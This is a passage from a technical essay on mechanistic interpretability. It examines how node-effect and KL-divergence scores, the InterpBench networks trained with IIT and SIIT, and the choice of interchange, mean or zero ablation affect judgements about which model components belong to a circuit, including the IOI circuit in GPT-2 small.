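Both alternatives reveal the change among wrong answers. But their values are close to zero when the near-tie flips, so they can't replace a count of changed answers.

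It is harder to say how many nats are too many. Mechanistic Validity's *D03 — KL Divergence*, an online guide to the measure, treats an average below 0.01 nats as a near-perfect match and one between 0.1 and 1 as a sign of missing components. These are rules of thumb, and the near-tie would count as a near-perfect match under the first. The guide overstates its warning that this direction of KL does not penalise a circuit for giving high probability to tokens that the full model ignores. Probabilities add up to 1, so the circuit must give less probability to the other tokens. If it moves half of its probability to the ignored tokens and leaves the rest in proportion, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is within the guide's range for missing components.

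One can also normalise the divergence from the model's own output. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained an agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small by removing edges, and scored each circuit with

*f* = 1 − KL / KL_cut.

KL is the divergence between the full model's output and its output when every edge outside the circuit carries its activation from a second, "corrupted" input. KL_cut is the same divergence when every edge in the model carries its corrupted activation. The output should then match the model's output on the corrupted input, so KL_cut corresponds to the full source run. A perfect match with the full model gives *f* = 1, and an empty circuit gives *f* = 0. Gupta and colleagues' scale runs in the opposite direction and describes a single node rather than a whole circuit.

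Khadka's score avoids some of the difficulties described above. Its denominator can't be negative, because the unmodified model's divergence from itself is zero, which leaves nothing to subtract. The denominator is also unlikely to be close to zero, because Khadka pairs each input that elicits the behaviour with one that does not, instead of drawing both at random. Researchers could do the same for single nodes by dividing the divergence after the intervention by the divergence between the base and source outputs, and by using only pairs with different answers.

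The same score can mean different things for different behaviours. Before the search, Khadka discards all but 3,000 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges and measures how high *f* can still get. This ceiling is between 0.85 and 0.92 for completing the documentation of Python functions, depending on the variant of the task, and 1.00 for choosing a pronoun that fits a name. A circuit that scores 0.92 could be as good as possible for the documentation task but would be clearly incomplete for the pronoun task, so Khadka sets a separate target for each behaviour, slightly below its ceiling.

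## What the measures found in models with known circuits and in GPT-2 small

Neither measure has an agreed threshold, so scores from networks with known circuits are a useful reference. Gupta and colleagues made such networks by compiling programs into transformers and then training other transformers to follow them. They also measured node effects in GPT-2 small, which was not designed to contain a particular circuit.

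### From a program to a trained network

The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP layers can do. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a standard transformer. They point out in *Tracr* (2023) that the known structure of such a model can serve as ground truth for testing interpretability methods. For example, the program that computes the running fraction of x's needs two nodes. The MLP in the first layer detects each x, and an attention head in the second layer averages these detections over the sequence so far (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, 2026).

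Unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights and activations, which could make the circuit too easy to find. Gupta and colleagues therefore used each compiled model only as the high-level model and trained a new transformer to implement the same circuit. The new transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, compared with the usual one or two in compiled models, so that some heads are left out of the circuit. Each compiled head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new transformer, and each compiled MLP corresponds to the MLP in the same layer.

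The training uses three losses. Here *H* is the high-level model, *L* is the network being trained, *V* is a step of the program, Π(*V*) is the set of nodes aligned with that step, and *N* is a non-circuit node.

- **Behaviour loss:** Loss(label(base), *L*(base)). The network should give the right answer when nobody intervenes.
- **IIT loss:** Loss(IntInv(*H*, base, source, *V*), IntInv(*L*, base, source, Π(*V*))). The network and the program should give the same answer after the same intervention.
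- **Strictness loss:** Loss(label(base), IntInv(*L*, base, source, *N*)). The network should still give the right answer for the base input after an intervention on a non-circuit node.

IIT uses the first two losses, and SIIT adds the strictness loss. For each pair of inputs, the SIIT algorithm picks one program step and one non-circuit node at random and updates the weights three times, once for each loss.

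The 3*x* + 2 network shows why the strictness loss matters. The claimed circuit is *A* = 3*x*, and the other two nodes are *B* = *x* and *C* = 2 − *x*, whose *x* terms cancel. The table compares this leaky network with a clean one in which *B* is always 0 and *C* is always 2. The base input is 1, the source input is 4, and each loss is a squared error.

| Loss | Leaky network | Clean network |
|---|---|---|
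| Behaviour | 0 | 0 |
| IIT, replacing *A* | 0 | 0 |
| Strictness, replacing *B* | 9 | 0 |
| Strictness, replacing *C* | 9 | 0 |

Training with IIT does not favour the clean network. The strictness loss does, but in a regression task its effect weakens as the leak shrinks. If replacing a node shifts an otherwise correct output by 0.05, just enough for Gupta and colleagues to count an effect, the squared error is only 0.0025.

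Gupta writes on the project's web page that the team also considered limiting the influence of nodes outside the circuit by freezing their weights or stopping gradients from flowing there, but that neither method worked as well. This is possibly because the networks started from random weights and had very small residual streams. A frozen random node still adds noise, which easily overlaps with the signal in a small residual stream.

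The strictness loss also competes with the IIT loss. Gupta and colleagues varied its weight on four tasks, training for at most ten epochs, and got the best average results when it was half that of the other two losses. Lower weights meant that more interventions on non-circuit nodes changed the output, while higher weights meant that the aligned nodes matched the program less well. For the 16 main networks, they used weights between 0.4 and 1 for every task except the fraction of x's, where they used 10.

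### What a zero IIT loss leaves open

Gupta's objection to the proof behind IIT rests on Beckers and Halpern's definition of constructive abstraction. That definition divides the network's variables into one group for each variable of the high-level model, plus a group of leftovers. A map then translates every state of the network into a state of the high-level model and ignores the leftovers. The argument runs as follows:

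1. Constructive abstraction requires the network and the high-level model to agree after every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart.
2. Fixing the value of a leftover node places no restriction on the aligned nodes, which could still take any values. The network states compatible with this intervention therefore translate into all possible states of the high-level model.
3. The only high-level intervention that leaves all states possible is the empty one, in which nothing changes.
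4. So after any intervention on leftover nodes alone, the network must give the same output as the untouched high-level model.
5. The IIT loss includes no such interventions. It can be zero even if the condition in step 4 fails.

The argument shows that IIT needs an extra condition, but Gupta overstates what SIIT achieves by writing that it "plugs the hole". The strictness loss uses only values that a node takes on inputs in the dataset, whereas Beckers and Halpern's definition allows any value. Suppose a network has two hidden units, *h*₁ = *x* and *h*₂ = 0, where *x* is 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if *h*₁ − *h*₂ is greater than 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The program returns *x*, and the claimed circuit is *h*₁. All three losses are zero, because an interchange intervention on *h*₂ replaces 0 with 0. But setting *h*₂ to 1 when *x* is 1 changes the output from 1 to 0, so the program is not a constructive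 abstraction of this network.

This gap is harmless for most purposes. The network never sets *h*₂ to 1 on any input, so a researcher studying how it computes its answers can ignore what would happen if it did. The gap matters if somebody later uses the network on other kinds of input, because Gupta and colleagues expect the strictness loss to keep non-circuit nodes constant only on inputs like those in training.

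### Node effects inside and outside the known circuits

For each of the 16 main tasks, Gupta and colleagues trained one network with SIIT and another with IIT, which used the same settings except for a strictness weight of zero. All of these networks passed every test of their aligned nodes on the validation data. The two networks for each task also have the same nodes, so they can be compared node by node.

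Several nodes outside the circuit had much higher node effects in the IIT networks than in their SIIT counterparts. In the seven tasks that Gupta and colleagues picked at random to examine closely, effects outside the circuit were consistently high under IIT and low in both the SIIT and the compiled Tracr models. Normalised KL divergence gave a similar result on five classification tasks. Most IIT networks had high values outside the circuit, while the SIIT networks had a clear gap between circuit and non-circuit nodes.

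The next table gives the node effects in the SIIT networks. The case numbers are those of the benchmark.

| Task | Circuit nodes | Highest non-circuit node |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's so far (case 3) | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Extract the unique tokens (case 21) | 0.13 to 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Label tokens as rare, common or frequent (case 18) | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Return the input unchanged (case 8) | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.01 |
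| Detect a rising or falling trend (case 13) | 0.23 to 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Remove consecutive duplicates (case 19) | 0.37 to 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Fraction of open minus closed tokens (case 4) | 0.71 to 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Nine other classification tasks | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In 12 of the 16 networks, every node outside the circuit has an effect that rounds to 0.00. Such a node could still change almost one answer in 200, but the circuit nodes have much larger effects.

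Gupta and colleagues conclude that non-circuit nodes in SIIT networks "do not affect the output". This is too strong for case 3, where the upper quartile for nodes outside the circuit is 0.02, so the node that scores 0.09 is probably not the only one that affects the output. Squared error penalises small effects only weakly, which may be part of the reason. It can't be the whole reason, because case 4 is also a regression task and shows no such effects. The strictness weight of 10 suggests that case 3 was difficult to train.

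### Low scores among circuit nodes

Some circuit nodes in the table also have low scores. In case 21, the quartiles for circuit nodes are 0.13, 0.14 and 0.36, so half of the nodes in a known-correct circuit change no more than about one answer in seven when replaced. Dilution probably explains this, since replacing a node that tracks repeated tokens can only change an answer where the base and the source differ in their repetitions.

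Case 8 is more surprising because at least one of its circuit nodes has an effect of 0.00. The quartiles of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 fit a circuit with just two nodes, one scoring 0 and the other 1. The accuracy of 100% on aligned nodes rules out a training failure at the node with zero effect, at least on the validation data. On that data, the network and the compiled program always agree after an intervention on an aligned node, so they disagree with the label equally often and the node has the same effect in both. The program itself must therefore contain a step that can take its value from another input without changing the answer.

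A node can therefore belong to a circuit but have little influence on the answer, even when the circuit is known exactly. InterpBench counts a node as part of the circuit if the compiler gave it a step of the program, whereas node effect measures whether replacing that node alone changes answers. A low score is good evidence that the swap rarely changes answers on these inputs, but using low scores to decide which nodes to leave out of the circuit would have led to a mistake in case 8.

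A cut-off of 0.1 would classify every other node in the 16 networks correctly, since the lowest remaining circuit node scores 0.13 and the highest non-circuit node 0.09. The margin is narrow, and the two scores come from different networks. Within case 3, for example, any cut-off between 0.09 and 1 would work. Looking for a gap among the nodes of one network is safer than reusing a threshold from another.

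### Testing networks on what they were trained to do

As with normalised KL divergence, low node effects in SIIT networks mainly show that the training worked, because the strictness loss penalises wrong answers after the same interventions. They are weak evidence that the nodes outside the circuit are irrelevant in any wider sense, or that node effect would detect their relevance if they were relevant.

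The IIT networks are better evidence that the measure is useful, because nothing in their training pushed non-circuit nodes towards high or low scores. These networks had passed every test on their aligned nodes, so a researcher who tested only the circuit would have accepted them as correct. Intervening on the remaining nodes revealed that some of them also influenced the output. The compiled Tracr models test whether the measure gives low scores when it should, because the compiler, rather than a strictness loss, keeps non-circuit nodes out of the computation. Those nodes do score low, but this is a weak test because they mostly output zeros.

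Gupta and colleagues also measured the effects on held-out test data, so the networks can't have passed just by memorising the training pairs. However, the same random procedure generates the training and test inputs for each task, so the results can't show what the non-circuit nodes would do on unusual inputs.

Another reply is that the strictness loss changed the nodes themselves. According to Gupta's web page, it drastically reduced the magnitude of some non-circuit nodes. A node that adds very little to the residual stream is less likely to matter under any test, including tests not used in training. A more direct check is to use a different replacement activation. Mean ablation of single nodes gave almost the same results, but zero-ablating some non-circuit nodes had substantial effects. Several of the networks also lost much of their accuracy when Gupta and colleagues ablated all the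 non-circuit nodes together.

The circularity may also affect the benchmark's main purpose, comparing methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one by one and checks the effect of each removal, did significantly better than edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates these effects from gradients. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in SIIT networks are very small, possibly because they trained the networks until both accuracy measures reached 100%. If so, EAP's poor result may be partly due to how the networks were trained. A variant that averages gradients over several intermediate inputs did about as well as ACDC, so the problem doesn't affect all gradient methods.

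### GPT-2 small

Gupta and colleagues used their 10,000 IOI samples to compare the 26 heads of the published circuit with the other nodes of GPT-2 small, except the first-layer MLP. InterpBench also includes a small network that they trained with SIIT on a simplified IOI circuit, so we can compare the two models on the same task.

| Model and nodes | Mean | Standard deviation | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
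| GPT-2 small, inside the circuit | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.008, 0.014, 0.024 |
| GPT-2 small, outside the circuit | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.007, 0.008, 0.008 |
| SIIT network, inside the circuit | – | – | 0.86, 0.99, 1.00 |
| SIIT network, outside the circuit | – | – | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

On average, nodes in the published circuit have about three times the effect of the others. The true ratio may be larger, because every score may include the model's ordinary error rate of about 0.007. Subtracting this leaves averages of 0.021 inside the circuit and 0.002 outside, a ratio of about ten.

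Still, the two groups overlap. The lower quartile inside the circuit equals the upper quartile outside it, so about a quarter of the circuit's heads score no higher than the top quarter of the heads that Wang and colleagues left out. The mean outside the circuit is higher than the upper quartile, so some nodes there must score well above the rest. Gupta and colleagues confirm that some nodes outside the circuit have a higher effect than some nodes in it.

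The scores inside the circuit are also very low. The 26 heads have a mean score of 0.028 and a standard deviation of 0.041, so no head can score above about 0.24. This means that no single head in this well-known circuit changes more than about a quarter of the answers. Three quarters of the heads change fewer than 2.5%. The cut-off of 0.1 that worked for the SIIT networks would exclude most of the published circuit.

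The first MLP has by far the highest effect. Replacing its activation changes the answer in 99.9% of cases. Gupta and colleagues describe its status as problematic and excluded it because Wang and colleagues had not studied it. Counting it as a non-circuit node would raise the mean effect outside the circuit from 0.009 to about 0.017.

Wang and colleagues' claim was about attention heads, so excluding this MLP is fair to them. But the score rules out the stronger claim that the 26 heads produce the behaviour and everything else is irrelevant. The first MLP transforms every token before any later layer processes it, so replacing its activation probably gives the rest of the model information about the words of a different sentence. This would presumably break many other behaviours too. The score therefore doesn't show that the first MLP determines which name to give, because node effect can't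 distinguish a node that carries out a step of the algorithm from one that supplies general information about the input.

### An incomplete circuit, redundancy or a poor test

One explanation for the overlap is that the published circuit is incomplete, and the high-scoring nodes outside it are parts that Wang and colleagues missed or chose to leave out. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* provides evidence for this from a different kind of test, reporting that the IOI circuit is much less faithful than first claimed when tested with a more precise method. But incompleteness doesn't explain the low scores of the heads inside the circuit, because adding nodes to a circuit doesn't change the node effects of those already in it.

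Redundancy, which Gupta and colleagues themselves suggest, explains those low scores better. Several heads share each step of the IOI algorithm, so if one of them carries information from the wrong sentence, the others can still outweigh it. The SIIT network for IOI lacks this redundancy because each step of its program corresponds to an entire layer. Its scores are therefore not strictly comparable with those of GPT-2 small, since replacing a step in the SIIT network removes everything that carries that step, while replacing a head in GPT-2 small may remove only a fraction of it.

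Node effect may also be a poor test for this model, since it misses any shift in the probabilities that leaves the answer unchanged. Using random source sentences lowers the scores further. If a head records only whether the repeated name came first or second, and both orders are equally common, half of all swaps have no effect.

These explanations are compatible, and they lead to different predictions:

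- If the circuit is incomplete, ablating all the nodes outside it together should damage the behaviour.
- If several heads do the same job, replacing them all in one run should change far more answers than their separate effects add up to.
- If the count of changed answers is too coarse, a graded measure on the same interventions should show large shifts for heads that now score close to zero.

The last prediction would be easy to check with normalised KL divergence, but Gupta and colleagues report only node effect for GPT-2 small. I can't confidently choose a single explanation from the existing figures. Redundancy and a coarse count seem the most likely reasons for the low scores inside the circuit, while the first MLP and the few high scores elsewhere suggest that the circuit is incomplete.

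There may also be no single correct circuit to compare the scores with. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) say they know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. Gupta and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from GPT-2 small and use the overlap to argue for benchmarks with known circuits.

### How later work uses these networks

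InterpBench has since grown to 86 networks. For the 69 later ones, Gupta and colleagues adopted training changes that Anders and Garriga-Alonso had suggested in *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks*. The changes were to add the three losses together and update the weights once, which makes training more stable, and to intervene on random sets of non-circuit nodes instead of one node at a time. For these networks, Gupta and colleagues report only strict accuracy, which can fail to reveal a single non-circuit node that influences the output.

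Many of the added tasks are also very simple. Several apply a function such as the sine or the cube to each element of a sequence, which may need only one MLP layer. Of the 84 networks based on RASP programs, Tan and colleagues excluded one as defective and 48 because their circuits were the same as those of eight networks they kept. The strictness loss has therefore produced fewer different circuits than the number of networks suggests.

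Tan and colleagues needed more examples to train a graph neural network (a network that takes graphs as its input) to recognise circuits, so they applied SIIT to 30 further programs. One program failed to compile in time, and 21 of the trained transformers did not reproduce their program's behaviour on held-out inputs, which left eight. This check covers only ordinary outputs, and the leaky 3*x* + 2 network would pass it. The claim that non-circuit nodes are inert in the eight new networks therefore depends on the training method.

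Other researchers assume that the labels in InterpBench are correct. Khan and colleagues tested whether AI agents can explain what the parts of a circuit do. They labelled 163 nodes in 84 of the networks by tracing each node to the step of the RASP program it should carry out. These labels rely mostly on the aligned nodes following the program, which is the better-tested half of the circuit claim. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) relies more on the other half, that non-circuit nodes don't influence the output. It scores the circuits found by its regression method on 16 InterpBench tasks and IOI by how much their connections differ from the known ones. If a non-circuit node does influence the output, as in case 3, a method that correctly detects this influence gets a worse score.

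MIB, a 2025 benchmark whose authors include Gupta and Arcuschin, puts more weight on behaviour. According to Khan and colleagues, it uses two metrics to score how faithfully a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Such metrics don't require a known circuit, so they also work for ordinary language models. But they test a circuit as a whole, so they don't replace checking individual nodes outside it.

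Gupta now calls the project elegant but "completely useless", and writes on the web page that "Things don't scale". The team took far too long to get the training to work even for Tracr programs, and the number of possible interventions grows exponentially if every combination of nodes has to be controlled. Tan and colleagues' results fit this judgement, since 21 of their 30 candidates failed, although they may have had less time to tune each network. But researchers were still using InterpBench in 2026, which suggests that "useless" is too harsh, at least for research on small models.

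His objection applies much more to building networks with known circuits than to measuring node effects. Testing nodes one at a time takes little enough computation that Gupta and colleagues could do it for GPT-2 small, without training anything. The exponential growth begins when one also tests combinations of nodes.

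## How the replacement activation changes the verdict

Gupta and colleagues define both measures with interchange interventions, but the same procedure works with any replacement activation. The usual alternatives are mean ablation, which replaces a node's activation with its average over a dataset, and zero ablation, which replaces it with zeros. The choice can decide the result. In one InterpBench network, a non-circuit node scores 0.00 with interchange interventions and mean ablation, but 1.00 with zero ablation.

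### What each replacement removes

We can write a node's activation on an input *x* as *a*(*x*) = *m* + *v*(*x*), where *m* is the node's average activation over the task's inputs and *v*(*x*) is the part that varies with *x*.

- **Interchange** keeps *m* and swaps *v*(base) for *v*(source). It tests whether the output depends on information that varies between inputs.
- **Mean ablation** keeps *m* and removes *v*(base). It tests whether the network needs that variation.
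- **Zero ablation** removes both. It tests whether the network needs the node at all, including any constant that the node supplies.

When a node adds its activation directly to a numerical output, the average squared shift in that output depends only on the activation's mean, *m*, and variance, σ². It is 2σ² for an interchange whose source is drawn independently of the base, σ² for replacement with the mean, and σ² + *m*² for replacement with zero. The table applies these formulas to the 3*x* + 2 network, with whole numbers from 1 to 4 as inputs. It covers the leaky version, where the *x* terms in *B* = *x* and *C* = 2 − *x* cancel, and the clean version, where *C* is always 2.

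| Node | Interchange | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* = 3*x* | 22.5 | 11.25 | 67.5 |
| *B* = *x* (leaky) | 2.5 | 1.25 | 7.5 |
| *C* = 2 − *x* (leaky) | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| *C* = 2 (clean) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The clean *C* carries no information about the input, yet zero ablation rates it as more influential than the leaky *C*.

### Nodes that contribute a constant

Any node that adds the same vector on every task input passes the interchange test, as the clean *C* does, however large that vector is. For example, suppose the clean network had *C* = 1,002 and added a fixed −1,000 at the output. Interchanging *C* would still change nothing, but zeroing it would shift every answer by 1,002.

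We can also move a constant out of a node without changing what the network computes. If *C* is 0 and the network adds a fixed 2 at the end, its output stays the same on every input, but the effect of zeroing *C* falls from 1 to 0. The result of zero ablation therefore depends partly on where a network stores its constants. This is one way to interpret Wang and colleagues' objection that zero is an arbitrary reference point.

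A component that passes the interchange test may still influence the output on inputs outside the task. Suppose that *C* = 2 + max(0, *x* − 10). *C* is always 2 on inputs from 1 to 10, so it passes. On *x* = 15 it is 7, and the network returns 52 instead of the 47 it would return if *C* were still 2. Zero ablation on inputs from 1 to 10 would show that *C* affects the output, but not that *C* varies on other inputs.

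A component's constant output can be part of the behaviour being studied. Every IOI sentence calls for a name, so a head might raise the scores of all names by the same amount in every sentence. Replacing its activation with one from another IOI sentence would then leave its contribution unchanged. In *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name. They recommend mean ablation to those who take that mechanism as given and want to know how the model selects between the names.

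Miller and colleagues also show how the choice of replacement activation can distort an evaluation. Conmy and colleagues, who developed ACDC, had tested circuit-finding algorithms on the compiled Tracr model that computes the running fraction of x's. Their answer key included a connection from the input to the attention head in the second layer. Miller and colleagues found that the head uses this connection only to get the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, but resampling does not. The answer key was based on zero ablation while the algorithms used or approximated resampling, so the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. After Miller and colleagues adjusted the other two algorithms to work on connections, as ACDC already did, and used an answer key based on resampling, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

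One of the InterpBench networks may contain a similar case. In the network that returns its input unchanged (case 8), at least one circuit node has an effect of 0.00 under both interchange and mean ablation, but zeroing any of the circuit nodes changes 35% of answers. A step that supplies a constant would produce this pattern.

### Single-node checks on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main SIIT networks with interchanges, then checked them by repeating the single-node tests with mean and zero ablation. The table gives the highest score of any non-circuit node under each replacement, and the range of circuit-node scores under zero ablation.

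| Task | Non-circuit, interchange | Non-circuit, mean | Non-circuit, zero | Circuit, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's (case 3) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.428 | 0.720 to 0.968 |
| Open minus closed tokens (case 4) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.000 | 0.821 to 0.978 |
| Return the input (case 8) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.346 |
| Count words by length (case 11) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.113 | 0.779 to 0.788 |
| Rare, common or frequent (case 18) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.112 | 0.043 to 0.545 |
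| Remove consecutive duplicates (case 19) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.067 | 0.301 to 0.351 |
| Detect spam (case 20) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| Extract unique tokens (case 21) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.107 | 0.000 to 0.824 |
| Repeat tokens incrementally (case 26) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.013 | 0.152 |
| Seven other tasks | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.174 to 0.799 |

Mean ablation gives the same maximum as interchange in every network. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both replacements preserve the part of a node's activation that is constant across inputs.

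Under zero ablation, half of the networks have a non-circuit node with a measurable effect. Case 4 is by far the worst, as its median non-circuit node changes 75% of answers and at least one changes all of them, more than any circuit node does. In cases 18, 20 and 21, too, some non-circuit node scores higher than some circuit node, so no cut-off on the zero-ablation scores would separate the two groups.

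### False circuits or an unreliable test

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may be "not entirely true", or that the result may come from using zero ablation, which is widely considered unreliable.

People usually distrust zero ablation because it can push later components outside their normal range. Suppose a node always writes 5 to one part of the residual stream, and a later neuron reads that number, *u*, and computes max(0, 4 − *u*). The neuron outputs 0 on every ordinary input. If we zero the node, *u* drops to 0, the neuron outputs 4, and the answer may change, although neither component carries any information about the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) makes this argument and reports that circuits needed more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation. But circuits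 would also need more components under zero ablation if the extra ones supplied constants that the model really uses.

Disruption of later components can't explain every effect of zero ablation in InterpBench. The node that scores 0.11 in case 11 is the MLP in the final layer, and no head or MLP comes after it. Its output must therefore affect the scores of the answers more or less directly. Mean ablation of the same node has no effect, so the network seems to depend on the constant part of that output.

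Constants also help explain why the two regression networks, cases 3 and 4, score highest. A missing constant too small to change a classifier's top answer can still exceed the regression tolerance of 0.05. If a network's ordinary errors were spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, losing a constant of 0.075 would push 75% of its outputs out of tolerance. This would be enough to produce the median score in case 4, where the correct outputs lie between −1 and 1.

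To explain why some non-circuit nodes had a high effect under zero ablation, Gupta and colleagues compared each node's average norm (the length of its activation vector) with the correlation between the network's output and the node's own output, translated directly into answer scores. Most of these nodes had very low norms and variances. Their example is a final-layer attention head in case 3, with an effect of 0.42 and a norm of 1.51 ± 0.55. They leave explaining the role of the final MLP in case 11, which has a normalised norm of 1.33 ± 0.55, to future work.

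This analysis does not settle much. If the ± figures describe variation between inputs, both norms vary by more than a third of their average, so neither is close to constant. A norm also doesn't show whether the activation points in a direction that affects the answer. Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation is more informative, because the only difference is that mean ablation puts *m* back. If the effect then disappears, it must have come from removing *m*.

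Several of these networks therefore most likely rely on constants from outside the circuit, which the strictness loss permits. If so, the circuits correctly describe how the output depends on the input, at least for the task's inputs, but we could not delete everything else and keep the same output. Zero ablation is a reasonable test of whether the rest of the network can be deleted, but a poor test of whether a circuit describes the input's effect correctly.

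### Missing information and misleading information

The spam network (case 20) shows the opposite disagreement. Its circuit nodes have an effect of 1.00 under interchange, 0.22 under mean ablation and 0.00 under zero ablation, so we would call them irrelevant if we used only zero ablation.

One possible arrangement would produce all three scores. Suppose the token embeddings already push the network towards the right answer with a strength of 1, and the circuit node pushes the same way with a strength of 5.

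- An interchange with a source that has the opposite answer gives 1 − 5 = −4, so the network answers wrongly.
- Zeroing the node leaves 1, so the network still answers correctly.
- If 22% of the correct answers are "spam", the node's average push towards "spam" is 5 × 0.22 − 5 × 0.78 = −2.8. Mean ablation then gives every spam item a score of 1 − 2.8 = −1.8, and the network gets exactly those 22% wrong.

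A network may perform just as well without a node's information, but worse when that information is wrong. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls this harm from wrong information "spoofing", and proposes replacing the node with whichever constant gives the lowest average loss. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do better on average, because its loss is an average over constants, none of which beats the best one. Zero, mean and resample ablation remove the same information about the input as the best constant does, so any further loss they cause is due to spoofing.

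Spoofing also explains why circuit nodes generally score lower under mean ablation. In ten of the classification networks, every circuit node scores 1.00 under interchange and between 0.22 and 0.79 under mean ablation. Without the information, a network's output is sometimes still right by chance, whereas an interchange can steer it towards a wrong answer. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which tests methods for finding the important parts of language models, corrects one of its scores for this difference. Its baseline accuracy was 0 with interchanges and about 0.5 when activations were replaced with zeros.

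Whether spoofing is a defect depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that non-circuit nodes do not affect the output, then wrong information in those nodes should not affect it either, so an interchange is the right test. Replacing a node's activation with the best constant is a better test of whether the network could do without that node's information.

Mean ablation can also produce an activation that the node never normally takes. Suppose a node is always −1 or +1, each equally often, and a later step squares it. Swapping one value for the other leaves the square at 1, but replacing the node with its mean, 0, changes the square to 0. The node therefore passes the interchange test and fails the mean test, even though the network uses only its square, which is normally constant.

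### How much the choice matters in other models

Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 how sensitive published results were to the choice of ablation method. They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same method. They then retested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by ablating everything outside it, which tests the whole circuit rather than single nodes.

Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit preserved 87% of the model's logit difference, the gap between its scores for the right and the wrong name. They replaced the other heads' activations with averages over sentences containing three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". When Miller and colleagues instead used activations from individual sentences of this kind, the percentage was systematically lower. This drop was statistically significant when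 they ablated nodes, but not when they ablated the connections between them. When they used averages, the percentage rose with the number of sentences averaged, probably because an average over only a few sentences still contains traces of their particular names.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found much less sensitivity to the replacement activation. They extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models and measured how much accuracy fell when they removed each circuit, first with zero ablation and then by replacing activations with averages over altered versions of the task's inputs. For circuits made of heads and MLP layers, the falls in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80 in the main setting, depending on how they had found the circuits. Their conclusions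 held under both kinds of ablation.

This is more reassuring for claims that a circuit matters than for claims that the rest of the model doesn't. Li and Subramani removed whole sets of components they had selected for importance, and replacing those with almost any activation will do damage. In InterpBench, zero and mean ablation disagree mostly about nodes outside the circuit, whose only contribution can be the constant part of their activation. Two methods can also correlate highly even if one consistently gives larger effects.

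Mean ablation sometimes lowers accuracy more than zero ablation does. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the neurons most important for different kinds of task in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In one domain, accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points with zeros and 6.2 with means. In another, it fell by 6.2 with zeros and 8.0 with means. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the replacement, yet *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often don't state the replacement or the reference distribution.

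### Choosing the source inputs

For interchanges, the reference distribution is the set of source inputs, so only nodes that respond to a difference between the base and the source can fail the test. The next table shows this for the base sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Source input | What differs from the base | Example of what the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
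| Same sentence, but Mary gives the drink | which name occurs twice | a head that tracks the place |
| Same wording with three new names | the names, and whether one repeats | a head that tracks the wording |
| Random IOI sentences | names, order and wording | a head that signals that a name comes next |
| Random text from the training data | almost everything | what is constant in all text |

Gao and colleagues encountered this problem when swapping activations between closely matched inputs. One of their tasks is to decide whether a variable in Python code holds a set or a string. To do so, the model copies the variable's name to a place where it can look up the type. Both inputs in each pair used the same variable name, so swapping activations between them could never reveal the components that copy the name. In early experiments, such swaps made it much easier to get good scores, but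 the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

Gao and colleagues use mean ablation, replacing each ablated activation with its average over the whole training distribution rather than over the task. This also removes information that is constant within the task but varies in other code, such as the fact that the program is about to use a variable. A stricter test would let any irrelevant node take any value it has in training, but they found this much harder to satisfy. They accept the weaker test partly because abnormal activations should harm performance far more often than they help, so the test is more likely to understate how good a circuit is than to overstate it.

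That argument also applies to single nodes, except in cases like the spam network. A low score under a harsh replacement is fairly good evidence that a non-circuit node is irrelevant, but a high score needs a second test to explain it. Taking replacement activations from a wider range of inputs makes the test harsher but less specific. Activations from random text may disrupt the model's general processing of English, and then a high score no longer shows that a node helps to choose between Mary and John. The source inputs should vary in everything claimed to be irrelevant and keep fixed what the claim takes for granted. Other IOI sentences meet this condition for the published IOI circuit, which is about choosing the right name, but not for a claim that the circuit also explains why the model outputs a name at all.

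## Replacing one node at a time and replacing all of them together

Claiming a circuit means claiming that all the nodes outside it are irrelevant, but node effect and normalised KL divergence are measured by replacing only one node per run. A joint ablation replaces several nodes in the same run, and its result doesn't follow from the single-node scores. A group of nodes can determine the output even if each scores zero separately, or have no effect together even if each scores high.

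### A vote and a cancellation

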